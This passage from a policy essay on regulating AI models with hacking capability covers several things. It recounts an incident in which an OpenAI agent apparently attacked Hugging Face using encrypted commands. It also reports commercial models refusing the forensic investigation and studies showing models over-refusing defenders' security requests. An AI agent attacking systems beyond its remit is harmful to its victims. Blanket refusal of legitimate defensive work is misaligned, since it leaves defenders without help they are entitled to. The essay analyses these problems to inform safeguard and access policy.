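Hugging Face's staff then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions with leading commercial models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This meant submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an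 open-weight Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Open-weight models also helped staff decipher most of the agent's encrypted commands, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Some commentators took this as a reason to avoid restrictions. An article from the think tank CEPA argues that restrictions at best delay determined attackers and at worst leave defenders behind. It also credits the Chinese model with "defusing the danger", but Hugging Face made the weaker claim that it used the model for forensic analysis. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

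The breach is better evidence against crude safeguards than against delaying releases. Fable was already on sale to the public, but Hugging Face needed a version that would help with an investigation. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack.

Earlier models had the same problem. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. The models refused more often when students said they had permission, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The researchers counted vague advice as a refusal, so the figures overstate how often the models gave no help. The models are also too old for these rates to describe current models.

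The model rule could make this worse. Its certifier approves a hosted model if the safeguards block the dangerous capability, so a developer could pass by refusing almost every request about hacking. The certifier should therefore test legitimate requests too. A filter that stopped all 50 test attacks but refused 22 of 50 requests for help securing a hospital's network should fail. Some mistakes will remain, because attackers and defenders can ask for the same thing in the same words.

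Approving defenders in advance would help if the terms suited an emergency. The security company PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic's programme for verified users didn't cover Fable 5. Anthropic also required logging and human review for that model, which is awkward when the data include a victim's passwords. A better programme would approve hospitals' security contractors before any attack and give them either a capable model to run themselves or a service that kept no data.

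A rule about releases might also not have covered the breach, because OpenAI never intended to release one of the models involved. Delaying releases could increase the risk of such breaches, because developers would spend longer using powerful models internally while most defenders lacked them. The duties to test and secure a model should therefore begin as soon as it has the dangerous capability, and the required insurance should also cover accidents during testing.

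### Who gets early access

Staged access leaves many defenders waiting, often small or foreign ones. Chinese firms were ineligible in Mosk's study, and CEPA describes fears in Brussels that Europe could lose access to the most advanced models. Access is also unequal when models help some defenders and refuse others, and the software developer Simon Willison sees the Hugging Face breach as strong evidence that this makes software harder to secure.

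If the developer chooses who gets early access, it may favour its largest customers. They could use the model to secure their systems, but also to build products before their competitors. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* describes how OpenAI instead uses identity checks to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A regulator could go further by publishing the criteria, hearing appeals and reserving places for open-source maintainers and companies that serve small clinics.

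Wider access makes it more likely that a criminal will gain access too. Suppose each approved organisation has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting a criminal use its account during the head start. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 1,000. This is another reason to give the model to clinics' software suppliers instead of the clinics, provided the suppliers have to deliver the repairs to all their customers at the same time.

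### Who ends up paying

Developers that expect to pay damages will try to recover the money from their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one AI company that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot's mistakes cost one agency $10 million a year, and a new law makes the AI company pay $6 million of that. The AI company raises its fee by $6 million, and both companies earn the same profits and spend the same amount on safety as before.

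A law that makes companies pay for harm they could previously ignore has a different effect. If patients can claim $6 million that nobody used to pay, the AI company and its customers have a new reason to prevent accidents. But the model also becomes less profitable to use, so they gain less from making it safer. Spending on safety rises if it can prevent most of the new cost, but may fall otherwise. The analysis covers everyday mistakes, not catastrophes, so it can't show how developers would respond to the risk of a pandemic.

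Higher fees are reasonable if they reflect the risk each customer creates. But a hospital that patches its software in two days might pay the same fee as one that takes three months. The developer could charge the faster hospital less, or make prompt patching a condition of the contract. It couldn't do either for hospitals that never buy its services, although criminals may use its model against them too.

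If a legislature regulates only the businesses that adapt AI models for particular uses, weak rules could make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds this effect in a theoretical model, where suitable standards for both the developer and those businesses can increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no such backfiring under different assumptions about costs and competition. The danger is therefore uncertain, but placing some duties on both developers and the businesses that adapt their models would guard against it.

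### Incentives that could work

The British scam policy also suggests that companies will invest in protection when they have to pay for other people's losses. Before the policy, a bank that received stolen money had little financial reason to stop it. Afterwards, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by no more than 23%. Some of this difference may be chance, since unusually high figures tend to fall anyway. But firms told the evaluators that the policy had led them to strengthen their checks or do so sooner.

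Unlike a bank, which can block a suspicious payment, an AI developer can't install a hospital's patches. It can pay for them, and the model rule gives it a reason to do so, but that reason depends on timing. In the earlier case, the flaw-finding model was ready on 1 March. Suppose ratings come out at the start of January, April, July and October, and the developer immediately pays for hospital updates that take three months to install. The hospitals pass in July and October, but the limit on release ends on 28 August, so paying for the updates doesn't let the developer release the model any sooner.

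If it had started in January, the rating could have become strong on 1 July, eight weeks before the limit ended. The rule therefore rewards developers for investing in defences before their models are ready, when the investment is most useful, but does little to reward those who start late. A legislature could change that by letting the certifier count an extra, unannounced inspection as one of the two passes.

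Early access can also motivate defenders, especially if they know when everyone else will get the model. A software supplier that has had the model for six months will struggle to explain why it didn't fix an easily found flaw, and its customers can ask about this before they renew their contracts. Volunteers face less of this pressure because they have no contracts to lose.

### A checklist for judging a proposed rule

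1. Does anyone receive more money, or keep their budget, because defences are weak?
2. Can a government, company or neglected sector block a release indefinitely?
3. Are the inspectors independent, and does someone repeat their measurements without warning?
4. Could an organisation improve its rating without becoming any safer?
5. Do developers that arrive late help pay for the defences they benefit from?
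6. Could several releases that each add little risk add up to a large increase?
7. Could a developer avoid a stricter rating by releasing a few weeks early?
8. Are developers and hospitals better off in court if they look for weaknesses than if they don't?
9. Do tests of safeguards count the defenders they refuse as well as the attacks they stop?
10. Can small and foreign defenders get early access, or prompt repairs from someone who has it?
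11. Does the rule cover dangerous models that developers use only internally?
12. Do customers with good defences pay less than customers with poor ones?
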